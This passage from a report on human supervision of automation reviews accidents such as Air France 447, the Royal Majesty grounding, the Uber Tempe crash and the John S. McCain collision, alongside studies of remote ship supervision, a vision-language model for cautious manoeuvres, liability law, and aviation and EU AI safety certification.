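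The aircraft was flying level, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed was only to set a known pitch and thrust and wait. Instead, he pulled back on the sidestick, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet, losing speed. A stall warning sounded briefly, then continuously from about 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He mostly kept pulling back, which deepened the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and found the aircraft falling at around 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up.

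By then valid airspeed readings had returned, but the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, and pulling up could make it stop. The aircraft hit the sea about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

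France's accident investigators found that the crew of Air France Flight 447 never identified the stall. The two co-pilots had not trained for manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and the cockpit gave them confusing and sometimes misleading cues. The accident is strong evidence that a takeover isn't complete just because a pilot has a hand on the stick. It doesn't prove that pilots can't take over suddenly, as critics of automation often claim, because other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and flown on safely.

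The accident also counts against the simple argument that having a second pilot makes a flight safe. Two qualified pilots were at the controls, and a third joined them nearly three minutes before the crash. The pilot monitoring said that they were climbing and told his colleague to go back down, but the pilots never agreed on what was happening. A second pilot helps only if at least one of the two can work out what is happening and get the other to act on it.

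### Watching when nothing happens

On Air France 447, an alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, but a supervisor often has to notice a failure that the automation has not detected. Psychologists call the sustained attention this requires **vigilance**. They have studied it since the 1940s, when British radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines.

Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one small step per second. Now and then it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate rose only slightly over the remaining hour. This result fits Bainbridge's warning about people's attention after half an hour.

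Watching a dial is duller than supervising a ship, so the exact percentages don't carry over. A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues came closer to real supervision. People steered and managed fuel on a simulated flight display while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught roughly four-fifths of these faults when the automation's reliability varied, but about a third when it stayed constant. People who trusted the automation looked at the gauges less, which was reasonable as long as it worked.

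This makes good automation harder to supervise than mediocre automation, and practice on a reliable system may make the supervisor worse at this part of the job. An alarm avoids the problem only if the system can detect the failure and somebody notices the alarm.

#### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, without allowing for wind or current. It sounded an alarm for about one second and displayed the letters "DR" in small type beside the position.

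The autopilot could not detect that the positions were now estimates, so it kept using them to steer, and the ship was on its planned route only on the display. The officers plotted the GPS position on the chart every hour, and it always matched the planned route because the autopilot was steering by the same false data. A separate Loran-C radio-navigation receiver on the bridge could have revealed the error, but the officers did not compare its position with the GPS position. The echo sounder could have warned them of shallow water, but somebody had set its alarm to a depth of zero.

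Wind and current pushed the ship about 17 miles off course over the next day and a half. On the second evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one marking the approach to Boston. He assumed it was that buoy without identifying it by eye, but it marked a wreck. The officer on the next watch did not see the second buoy he was expecting, but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported lights that did not fit the planned route, and later blue and white water ahead. At 10:25 p.m., the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the repairs and lost income cost about $7 million.

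The crew had more than 33 hours to notice the fault, and correcting it would have taken minutes. Several qualified officers took turns standing watch on board, so neither distance nor staffing explains the failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's overreliance on automation, and also criticised their training and the design of the equipment. The design was probably the easiest of these to fix. Software can do the monitoring that the crew did badly, by comparing two independent position sources and sounding an alarm until somebody responds.

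A remote centre that took the ship's position from the same GPS receiver would have displayed the same error. Supervisors ashore need independent checks even more than a crew on board, because they cannot look out and see that the buoy is the wrong one.

### Supervising a ship from shore

Experiments with shore-based supervisors are newer and fewer than those with drivers. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 gamers and trained navigators supervised simulated autonomous vessels. They watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one vessel or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, and worked with or without a decision-support system. Each person handled two events. The automation detected the first problem and handed over control, but the person had to detect the second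 and take over.

People performed worse with three vessels, less time, or no decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall, which suggests that the skills for this job overlap with both backgrounds. The longer wait bored people more but had only a minor effect on their performance.

The boredom result may be only limited reassurance for remote-command companies, because 30 minutes is a small part of a working shift. The participants also knew they were in an experiment and could expect something to happen. Everyone did the handover before the takeover, so practice could have made the takeover look easier than it would be for someone unprepared.

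*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) uses shore-control data to build a Bayesian network, which estimates how conditions such as time and boredom change the probability of an error. The time available mattered most, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator had advance warning. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with the time available. This agrees with the first study, but the data appear to come from the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation. The combined effect is still worth testing further, because fleet operators should worry most about a bored supervisor with very little time.

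Taking over quickly can also be a mistake. In another Norwegian simulator experiment, seven second-year deck officers each supervised eight encounters based on real traffic in a fjord. The system notified them one to two minutes before it would act and showed its proposed course on a chart, and they decided whether to intervene. They did well in simple encounters. In one complicated encounter, five of the seven intervened although the experts had judged the system's plan to be fine, and two of those interventions brought the ships dangerously close. Those two officers did not realise this, and afterwards told the researchers that they had understood the situation.

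Some officers intervened almost every time and others hardly at all. How well they thought they understood the system's reasoning had no clear relation to how often they were right. Seven people are too few to show how common such errors would be. But a supervisor who always takes over at once would have a perfect score for takeover time and would still sometimes replace a good manoeuvre with a bad one. A review of 100 studies by Zhang and colleagues likewise found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

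#### How long a ship's master needs

A supervisor who is not already at the controls also has to get there. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues treated an ordinary ship as autonomous from the master's point of view, since it runs without the master until an officer calls for help. The master then has to reach the bridge, understand the problem and take charge. They surveyed 47 experienced masters about such calls.

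| Masters' estimates, in minutes | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 | Not asked |
| Routine calls | 6.1 | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the time available exceeds the time needed by five minutes or more. But nine of the 47 respondents said they needed five minutes in an emergency, during which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The longest estimate was ten minutes, which is more than the average time available in the most stressful calls. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

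The figures are recollections, and people probably remember themselves as quicker than they were. The questionnaire also probably missed masters whose ships sank before they reached the bridge. Research on sleep inertia for EASA suggests that a master woken from deep sleep may need much longer to think clearly. On an ordinary ship, the officer who made the call keeps steering and can explain the problem. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, while 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective and 11 rated them as ineffective.

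Three minutes may be enough for the master to take over when a trained colleague meets them at the door. Under the proposal to leave the bridge unattended in open ocean, the master would have only a screen and a list of alarms, and would have to work out more of the situation alone. A person already seated in a remote centre does not have to walk to the bridge but has the same problem with the alarms. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundation models on the bridge* that early experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest takeovers will take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. They also know of no published demonstration of one person reliably supervising several ships in realistic conditions.

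### Software that buys time

Christensen and colleagues accept that the supervisor will be slow to take over, so they try to increase the time available by having the vessel do something cautious in the meantime. Their system, Semantic Lookout, uses a **vision-language model**, a type of AI that takes in images and text and produces text.

The model is meant for hazards whose meaning matters more than their shape. Conventional collision avoidance treats a buoy carrying a diver's flag as a small object to steer around. A sailor knows that people may be under the water nearby and keeps well away. After an alert, the system works as follows:

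1. Image software marks which parts of the camera picture are water.
2. A planner draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water and away from its edges, and numbers them.
3. The model receives the numbered picture and picks one path, or zero to hold position. It also describes the hazard and its reasons in a few words for the operator.
4. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model fails to answer or gives an invalid answer, the vessel holds position.

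The model can't invent a manoeuvre or change the voyage plan, which limits the harm a wrong answer can do. The operator can use a joystick at any time. The system first adds the joystick's input at half strength to its own command, then gradually shifts to full manual control. This avoids a jolt, and the delay hardly matters at one knot, but on a faster vessel a regulator might reasonably ask whether half strength counts as an immediate override.

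Christensen and colleagues tested the models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with diver's flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The fires and signs were AI edits of real photographs. They first tested whether a model could describe the hazard, its implications and a safe response. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored best, with 0.87 out of 1, but took 59 seconds per scene. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds. A vessel at 10 knots covers about 300 metres in 59 seconds and 30 metres in 5.7 seconds, so the faster model is the better choice for a moving ship. Another AI model marked the answers, which makes the scores less certain.

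Choosing a path was harder. At least 11 people judged each scene, and their combined answers determined which paths were acceptable and which were best.

| Method | Chose an acceptable option | Chose a best option | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the rightmost path | 50% | 13% | None |

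The model did better than these simple rules, but with 40 scenes the margins of error overlap. In nearly a third of the scenes, it chose an option that the human judges didn't accept. Most of the misunderstandings involved diver's flags and distant people in the water, which the models often mistook for buoys, and a mistake in these cases could kill someone. Newer models may do better, though a small flag in a wide camera view will remain hard to see.

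In simulations based on the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course took it 4.3 metres closer. But one scene accounted for more than half of the net gain, and after ten seconds the vessel was on average slightly closer to the fire than at the start.

The team also ran the whole sequence on *milliAmpère*, a small experimental ferry in a sheltered Norwegian harbour. Five operators in a remote centre each supervised one run with a diver's flag. A person raised the alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the ferry followed it until the operator took over with the joystick and brought it to the dock. All the parts worked together. In interviews, the operators wanted a constant, obvious sign of who was in control, shorter text, and the hazard marked on the camera picture so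 that they didn't have to look back and forth between the picture and a map.

Five runs with one kind of hazard can't show that the system makes takeovers safer. They also didn't test detection, because a person raised the alert. A separate monitor is supposed to raise it, but the team has tested that monitor on only a few maritime examples. If the monitor misses the flag, the model never receives the picture. The approach is most useful when the vessel has detected a problem and has half a minute to spare, and when stopping is not clearly the safest choice.

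### Experiments that would settle it

For cars, the useful measure is the share of takeovers that fail. Researchers could recruit owners who have come to trust a level 3 system after several months of use, and give them unannounced takeover requests in a realistic simulator or on a closed track. They would record the time to touch the wheel and count collisions and dangerous manoeuvres in the following minute. The sample has to be large because, if 1% of drivers fail, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 in a row succeed. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 drivers without a failure. Researchers could estimate the failure rate sooner if carmakers published what happened after every takeover request on the road.

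Resolving the dispute over one-pilot cruise in airliners would require a comparison that the EASA trials lacked. Researchers would randomly assign crews to fly the same overnight schedule with either one or two pilots awake, then introduce failures without warning, including the loss of airspeed readings that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle. They should judge the crews on whether they identified the problem and kept the aircraft within safe limits. A third group could include a pilot on the ground. Studying responses to TCAS requires no new experiment, because airlines can already use flight recorder data to compare manoeuvres flown by hand with those flown by the autopilot.

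A study of ship supervisors would need to have them work full shifts over several weeks, watching one, three or six vessels, with long periods between failures. Some failures should come without an alarm, as on the *Royal Majesty*, and some should affect two vessels at once. Half the participants would have a system that makes a cautious manoeuvre while they assess the situation, and the researchers would record needless interventions as well as missed ones. If supervisors of six ships did as well as supervisors of one, the case for remote fleets would be much stronger. The same design would work for drone coordinators, with more aircraft and the 14-hour days that the proposed American rule would allow.

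## Who answers for the outcome, and what must be proved first

Most of the law on responsibility for accidents is older than the automation. It usually holds whoever was in command responsible, even if that person had no time to act. Prosecutors and licensing authorities pursue pilots, masters and drivers as individuals, who can be imprisoned, while an airline, shipowner or insurer normally compensates the victims.

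### Who is responsible in law

Under ICAO's rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight even when somebody else, or the autopilot, is flying. A ship's master is responsible for the ship even while asleep. The table compares these roles with newer ones on whether the responsible person could have changed the outcome.

| Who answers | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
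| **Pilot in command** | Good, unless sensors fail | Seconds to minutes | Final, within any limits the software enforces |
| **Ship's master** | Depends on officers or, ashore, on the data link | Usually minutes | Final on safety |
| **Drone company under Part 108** | Data on the whole fleet | Months to change a design, seconds in a near-collision | Chooses the software and staffing |
| **Driver of a level 2 car** | Can see the road, but not what the software will do next | Often a second or two | Can brake or steer at any moment |
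| **User in charge (UK)** | Little until the car requests a takeover | The notice the car gives | Can take the controls |
| **Licensed operator (UK)** | Whatever the car sends | Minutes, for problems such as breakdowns | Can send help or withdraw the car |

The traditional rule works well when the person in command was in control. In 2012, the master of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* took it close to an Italian island and hit rocks, and 32 people died. He had chosen the route and had the authority to change it. An Italian court sentenced him to 16 years in prison, and the company settled its own criminal case for a €1 million fine.

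The match between responsibility and the ability to intervene is worst for drivers of level 2 cars. They have full authority, but the car may not warn them when it makes a mistake. Courts have begun to divide the blame. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned a third of the responsibility for a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash to the company and the rest to the driver, who had been looking for a dropped phone.

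*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) points out that the UN's law of the sea treats marine pollution as something people cause. If a remote or autonomous ship's software caused a spill with no human intervention, a lawyer could argue that the spill was not legally pollution. That argument should fail, since people built the ship and sent it to sea, and governments have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels. The MASS Code's requirement for a human master weakens the argument further.

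Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in shifting responsibility away from the driver when the car takes control. A company, usually the carmaker or software developer, must answer for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes the **user in charge**, who can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving by the car while it drives itself but still answers for matters such as insurance. If nobody aboard is in charge, a **licensed operator** oversees the journey. The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

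Under the British act, the user in charge loses this protection when they take over or when the notice period runs out. That is fair if the period gives them enough time to understand the traffic. But drivers in the Leeds simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, so someone could become legally responsible well before they were driving normally.

Under the act, a person who drives carelessly commits a crime, but a company whose software makes the same mistake mainly faces fines, orders to fix it, or loss of its authorisation. The company does commit a crime if it hides safety information from the regulator, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies.

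### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. Operators shut off backup cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also not fixed a recurring problem with clogged filters. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

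Elish's account of Air France 447 goes beyond press coverage to how autopilots are certified. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it disconnects when it should and gives the pilot the specified time to take over, but no certificate covers the autopilot and pilot working together. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

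This is a good criticism of certification, but Elish does not show how often blame is misplaced. She discusses a few famous accidents and says her subject is public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed its software, not the technicians, who could not tell that anything was wrong. The accidents became public only after investigators had identified the fault.

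The 737 MAX crashes are another counterexample, since most of the blame eventually went to Boeing, which agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal with US prosecutors. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when they could have seen that something was wrong and reporters want a cause before investigators have found one.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and video from a camera facing the driver.

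| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
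| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The software detected Herzberg in time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

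Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software paused whenever it detected an emergency, and it did not alert Vasquez when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not if it could only reduce the speed of impact.

According to the NTSB's speed data, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. With the brakes fully on, it could have stopped in about 21 metres on that road. Braking force takes a few tenths of a second to build up, so the car might still have hit her, but at perhaps 20 mph instead of 39.

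Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well the braking would have worked.

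Vasquez had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and avoid the crash. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and a television programme was streaming on her phone. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road.

But Uber had made Vasquez's failure more likely and more dangerous. It had stopped putting a second employee in each car about five months before the crash. Its cameras would have revealed operators using phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which would have accustomed her to uneventful trips.

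The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

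Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on one phone while the programme played on another, on the passenger seat. They also argued that, with only one employee in the car, a crash would happen eventually. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

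Elish's idea is a better description of how the punishment was divided than of who had control. Vasquez could have prevented the death and deserved some of the blame, but she had only seconds to act. The people who removed the second operator and disabled the brakes had months to think about those decisions, and none of them faced a criminal charge.

### The case for naming one person

The usual reply to Elish is that spreading responsibility too widely leaves nobody responsible. If the programmer, the manager and the supplier each made a small mistake, each can blame the other two. A master or pilot who knows they will answer for the result has a reason to check the equipment and to refuse to leave if it isn't fit. The prosecutor in the Tempe case put the argument more bluntly, saying that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

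This argument is strong for decisions that people have time to think about, such as whether to sail in bad weather. It is much weaker for continuous monitoring, because fear of punishment doesn't enable people to stay attentive for hours. Vasquez was already breaking a company ban on phones when the crash happened. Uber did more to address inattention afterwards by putting a second person back in the car and installing cameras that raised an alert if the operator looked away for several seconds.

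A named person therefore needs the means to do the job. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, stresses that a remote ship's master must be able to intervene in practice, not just be named on a document. Companies need a named person too, and European airlines must appoint an "accountable manager" with the authority to pay for whatever safety requires. By contrast, Uber's test programme had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite lacking experience in safety management.

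### Aviation's billion hours

Regulators also require evidence that a vehicle is safe before it enters service, because punishing the right person after a crash doesn't help the people who were in it. Aviation has the most exact rules. Engineers list every way an airliner's systems could fail and sort the failures by severity.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
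|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Major** | Much more work, or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Hazardous** | Crew barely coping, or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| **Catastrophic** | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The billion-hour figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, which allowed one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could occur at most once per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

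Engineers show that a design meets the target by combining the failure rates of its parts. Suppose either of two computers can fly the aircraft and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion, ten times better than required. But if just 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, 100 times too high. The two vanes on the Lufthansa A321 froze together, and a calculation that assumes independent failures would underestimate the chance of that.

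Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't give it a failure rate as they do for hardware. Regulators instead require more thorough development work for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. For the most critical software, developers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code.

#### Why nobody can fly the proof

Test flights cannot replace this analysis. If a failure occurs at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, that chance must be 5% or less, which requires λT to be at least 3. Showing a rate of no more than one failure per billion hours therefore takes three billion test hours without a failure.

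One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years. The world's roughly 30,000 airliners fly perhaps 90 million hours a year, so they would need more than 30 years, even if they all used the same system and it never changed. The A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours when the ATSB reported on the Qantas accident, which is less than 1% of the hours needed.

Cars wouldn't accumulate three billion hours any faster. At an average of 30 mph, that is 90 billion miles, which would take Waymo's fleet more than 400 years at four million miles a week. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if they had made every trip without a crash, that record would have shown only that the chance of a crash was below about one in 17,000 per trip.

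Simulation can cover more hours, but only the situations its designers thought to include. Uber's software would have passed its tests in a simulator that had no pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

### What ships and cars have to show

Shipping has no equivalent of the billion-hour target. Under the MASS Code, autonomous and remotely operated ships should be as safe as conventional ones, which Morgan considers perhaps the code's most important principle. Friedman notes that the code requires a risk assessment, in which the designer has to show that a particular ship meets the code's goals.

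Equivalence is fair because it holds crewless and conventional ships to the same level of safety, but it is hard to verify. The world loses about 30 of its roughly 100,000 merchant ships in a typical year, or one per 3,300 ship-years. Showing from experience that crewless ships sink no more often would take about 10,000 ship-years without a loss, which is 500 years for a fleet of 20. The designer and the regulator also first have to agree on which conventional ship to match, since the term covers both a well-run tanker and a neglected coaster.

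The main form of proof for driverless cars is the **safety case**, a documented argument, supported by evidence, which the new UN rules require. Its author might claim that the car avoids pedestrians, then divide this into claims about detecting them, predicting their movement and braking in time. A reviewer looks for the claim with the weakest support. Uber relied on the operator to intervene to make up for several software weaknesses. A reviewer could have asked for evidence that operators were watching, but Arizona had no approval process. The NTSB recommended that the state create one and that NHTSA make its voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory.

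Crash statistics can then test the argument on the road. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 80 million miles, or one per 2.7 million hours at 30 mph. To show that it is at least as safe as they are, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death, a distance Waymo's cars cover in little more than a year. Statistics work better for cars than for aircraft because people accept far more deaths on the road.

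Evidence from miles driven on public roads arrives only after the public has taken the risk, and after a major software update it is unclear how much the earlier miles count. Deaths are also too rare for an early comparison. Average human drivers would have caused only one or two over Waymo's first 127 million miles, so the company's comparison of serious injuries is more informative for now.

### What learned components change

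Aviation's method requires engineers to specify what each piece of software should do and trace how it does it. Machine learning doesn't fit this method. A program that recognises runways in camera pictures learns from thousands of examples, and no line of its code states what a runway looks like. EASA (2026) notes in a conference paper that such behaviour may be hard to describe through the usual requirements and can't be separated from the data and training behind it.

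Testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion. If the program recognises the runway in all of 100,000 test pictures, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3 in 100,000, and that holds only if the pictures resemble what the aircraft will meet. A set with little snow or low sun provides almost no evidence of how the program performs in those conditions.

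EASA applies the proof to the learning process. The developer must define the conditions in which the program will work, show that the data represent them, test how it copes with unfamiliar or disturbed inputs, and monitor it in service. This is sensible, but it doesn't produce a failure rate for engineers to use in the older calculation. For the most dangerous functions, the learned part will probably need a conventional system that can take over, as in run-time assurance.

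EASA also warns in its paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible when the automation is advanced. The first question, which is close to Elish's complaint, would apply to an autopilot certified on the assumption that the pilot will cope.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, which are levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. Comments closed in February 2026, and in September EASA still described the document as a proposal. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that Amazon, Boeing, Thales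 and the FAA were in the group that helped write it. According to the same article, a second proposal is expected in 2026 to put the framework into practice.

Guidance for the top level is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft covering operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The comment period closed on 12 August.

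### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but the article does not apply directly to most vehicles. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Article 2 of the act exempts products that have their own EU safety laws from most of its requirements, including Article 14. These products include cars, marine equipment and unmanned aircraft. Other articles amend the sector laws so that the European Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new rules for AI safety components. Article 108 does this for aviation, including crewed aircraft, and EASA responded with NPA 2025-07.

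The requirements for human oversight therefore come from different rules in each sector. In aviation they come from EASA's specifications, and for cars they come from the rules for approving new models, which draw heavily on the UN regulations. For ships they come from the marine equipment directive, which covers items such as radar and autopilots but not the duties of the master, so IMO and the flag states remain responsible for the human side of remote command.

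The arrangement is reasonable, because a general requirement for a stop button makes little sense on an aircraft in flight. Its weakness is that taking a requirement into account is a looser duty than meeting it, and applies only when the Commission writes new rules. Under this arrangement, the act can apply Article 14 directly to AI that manages a city's traffic lights, but not to AI that drives a car.

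## Aviation and maritime practices for designing shared control

Laws and codes require effective human oversight but leave most of the design to engineers. Pilots and ships' crews already have practices for sharing control with machines and with each other, many of them adopted after accidents. Few researchers have tested these practices in controlled trials. The evidence is mostly a record of what went wrong without them, so it is hard to judge how much each one reduces risk.

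### One controller at a time

The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a three-step spoken exchange when one pilot hands control of the aircraft to another. The pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls," the other replies "I have the flight controls," and the first repeats "You have the flight controls." The first pilot keeps flying until the reply comes, then looks to confirm that the other pilot has the controls.

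The procedure prevents two people from steering at once and avoids gaps when nobody is steering. The FAA attributes "numerous accidents" to confusion over who was flying, particularly between students and instructors, but doesn't count them. ATSB's *Who's in control?* recommends the same procedure after an Australian training aircraft ended up upside down beyond a fence. Experienced crews also fail to hand over control clearly. During the stall of Air France 447, one co-pilot took priority for his sidestick, and the other took it back almost at once without saying so.

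Speaking is not enough when control moves between machines, because the new controls may have different settings from the old ones.

#### The Predator B near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying an unmanned Predator B near the Mexican border. The ground station had two almost identical consoles. A pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could move control to the camera console.

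On the pilot's console, pushing one lever forward supplied fuel to the engine, and the middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the matching lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) recounts that the pilot's console froze and the pilot switched to the camera console without using the checklist, which called for moving that console's lever forward first. The lever was still in the middle when control switched over, so the fuel was cut off and the engine stopped.

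The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. His screen was not showing engine data, and the station used the same tone for every fault. Unsure whether the second console had frozen as well, he sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route. Without an engine, it sank out of radio range and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had identified the problem quickly.

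According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the checklist also called for a pilot at each console, and the pilot said he had been in a "hurry". The NTSB listed his failure to use the checklist first in its probable cause. That finding is fair, but the design should not have depended on the checklist, because people are most likely to skip one when a console freezes in flight. After the accident, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers on the two consoles disagreed. The NTSB had not received enough detail to judge the change. A more robust version would compare the new console's lever position with the actual position of the aircraft's fuel valve, since a frozen console may give the wrong positions for its own levers.

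#### The USS *John S. McCain*

The American destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking a tanker in the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. One sailor at the helm was controlling both steering and engines through touchscreens. The captain ordered a second sailor to take over the engines at the next console, called the lee helm. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) found that, during the transfer, somebody unintentionally moved the steering to the lee helm too.

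The steering worked throughout, but control had been transferred to a console where nobody was trying to steer. The helmsman found that his own controls did nothing and reported a loss of steering. The ship needed some right rudder to hold its course, and without it the ship began to turn left, towards the tanker. The lee helmsman then carried out an order to slow down, but the two throttles were not linked and he slowed only the left propeller, which tightened the turn. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, puts the transfer at 5:20:39. The ships collided at 5:24, and ten sailors died.

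Pressing an emergency button would have returned the steering to the helm and, according to NTSB findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, would probably have avoided the collision. The NTSB also found that the ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between consoles.

The system normally had a safeguard against accidental transfers, but the backup manual mode the crew was using removed it. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that the captain often ordered this mode because he distrusted the system, which kept signalling steering faults that were mostly false alarms.

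In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touchscreens on its destroyers with mechanical controls. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* describes how touchscreens let a crew transfer control of the steering and throttles to different stations, but also let them do it by accident. With two physical levers, a sailor can see and feel when one is further forward than the other.

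#### Copying the handover

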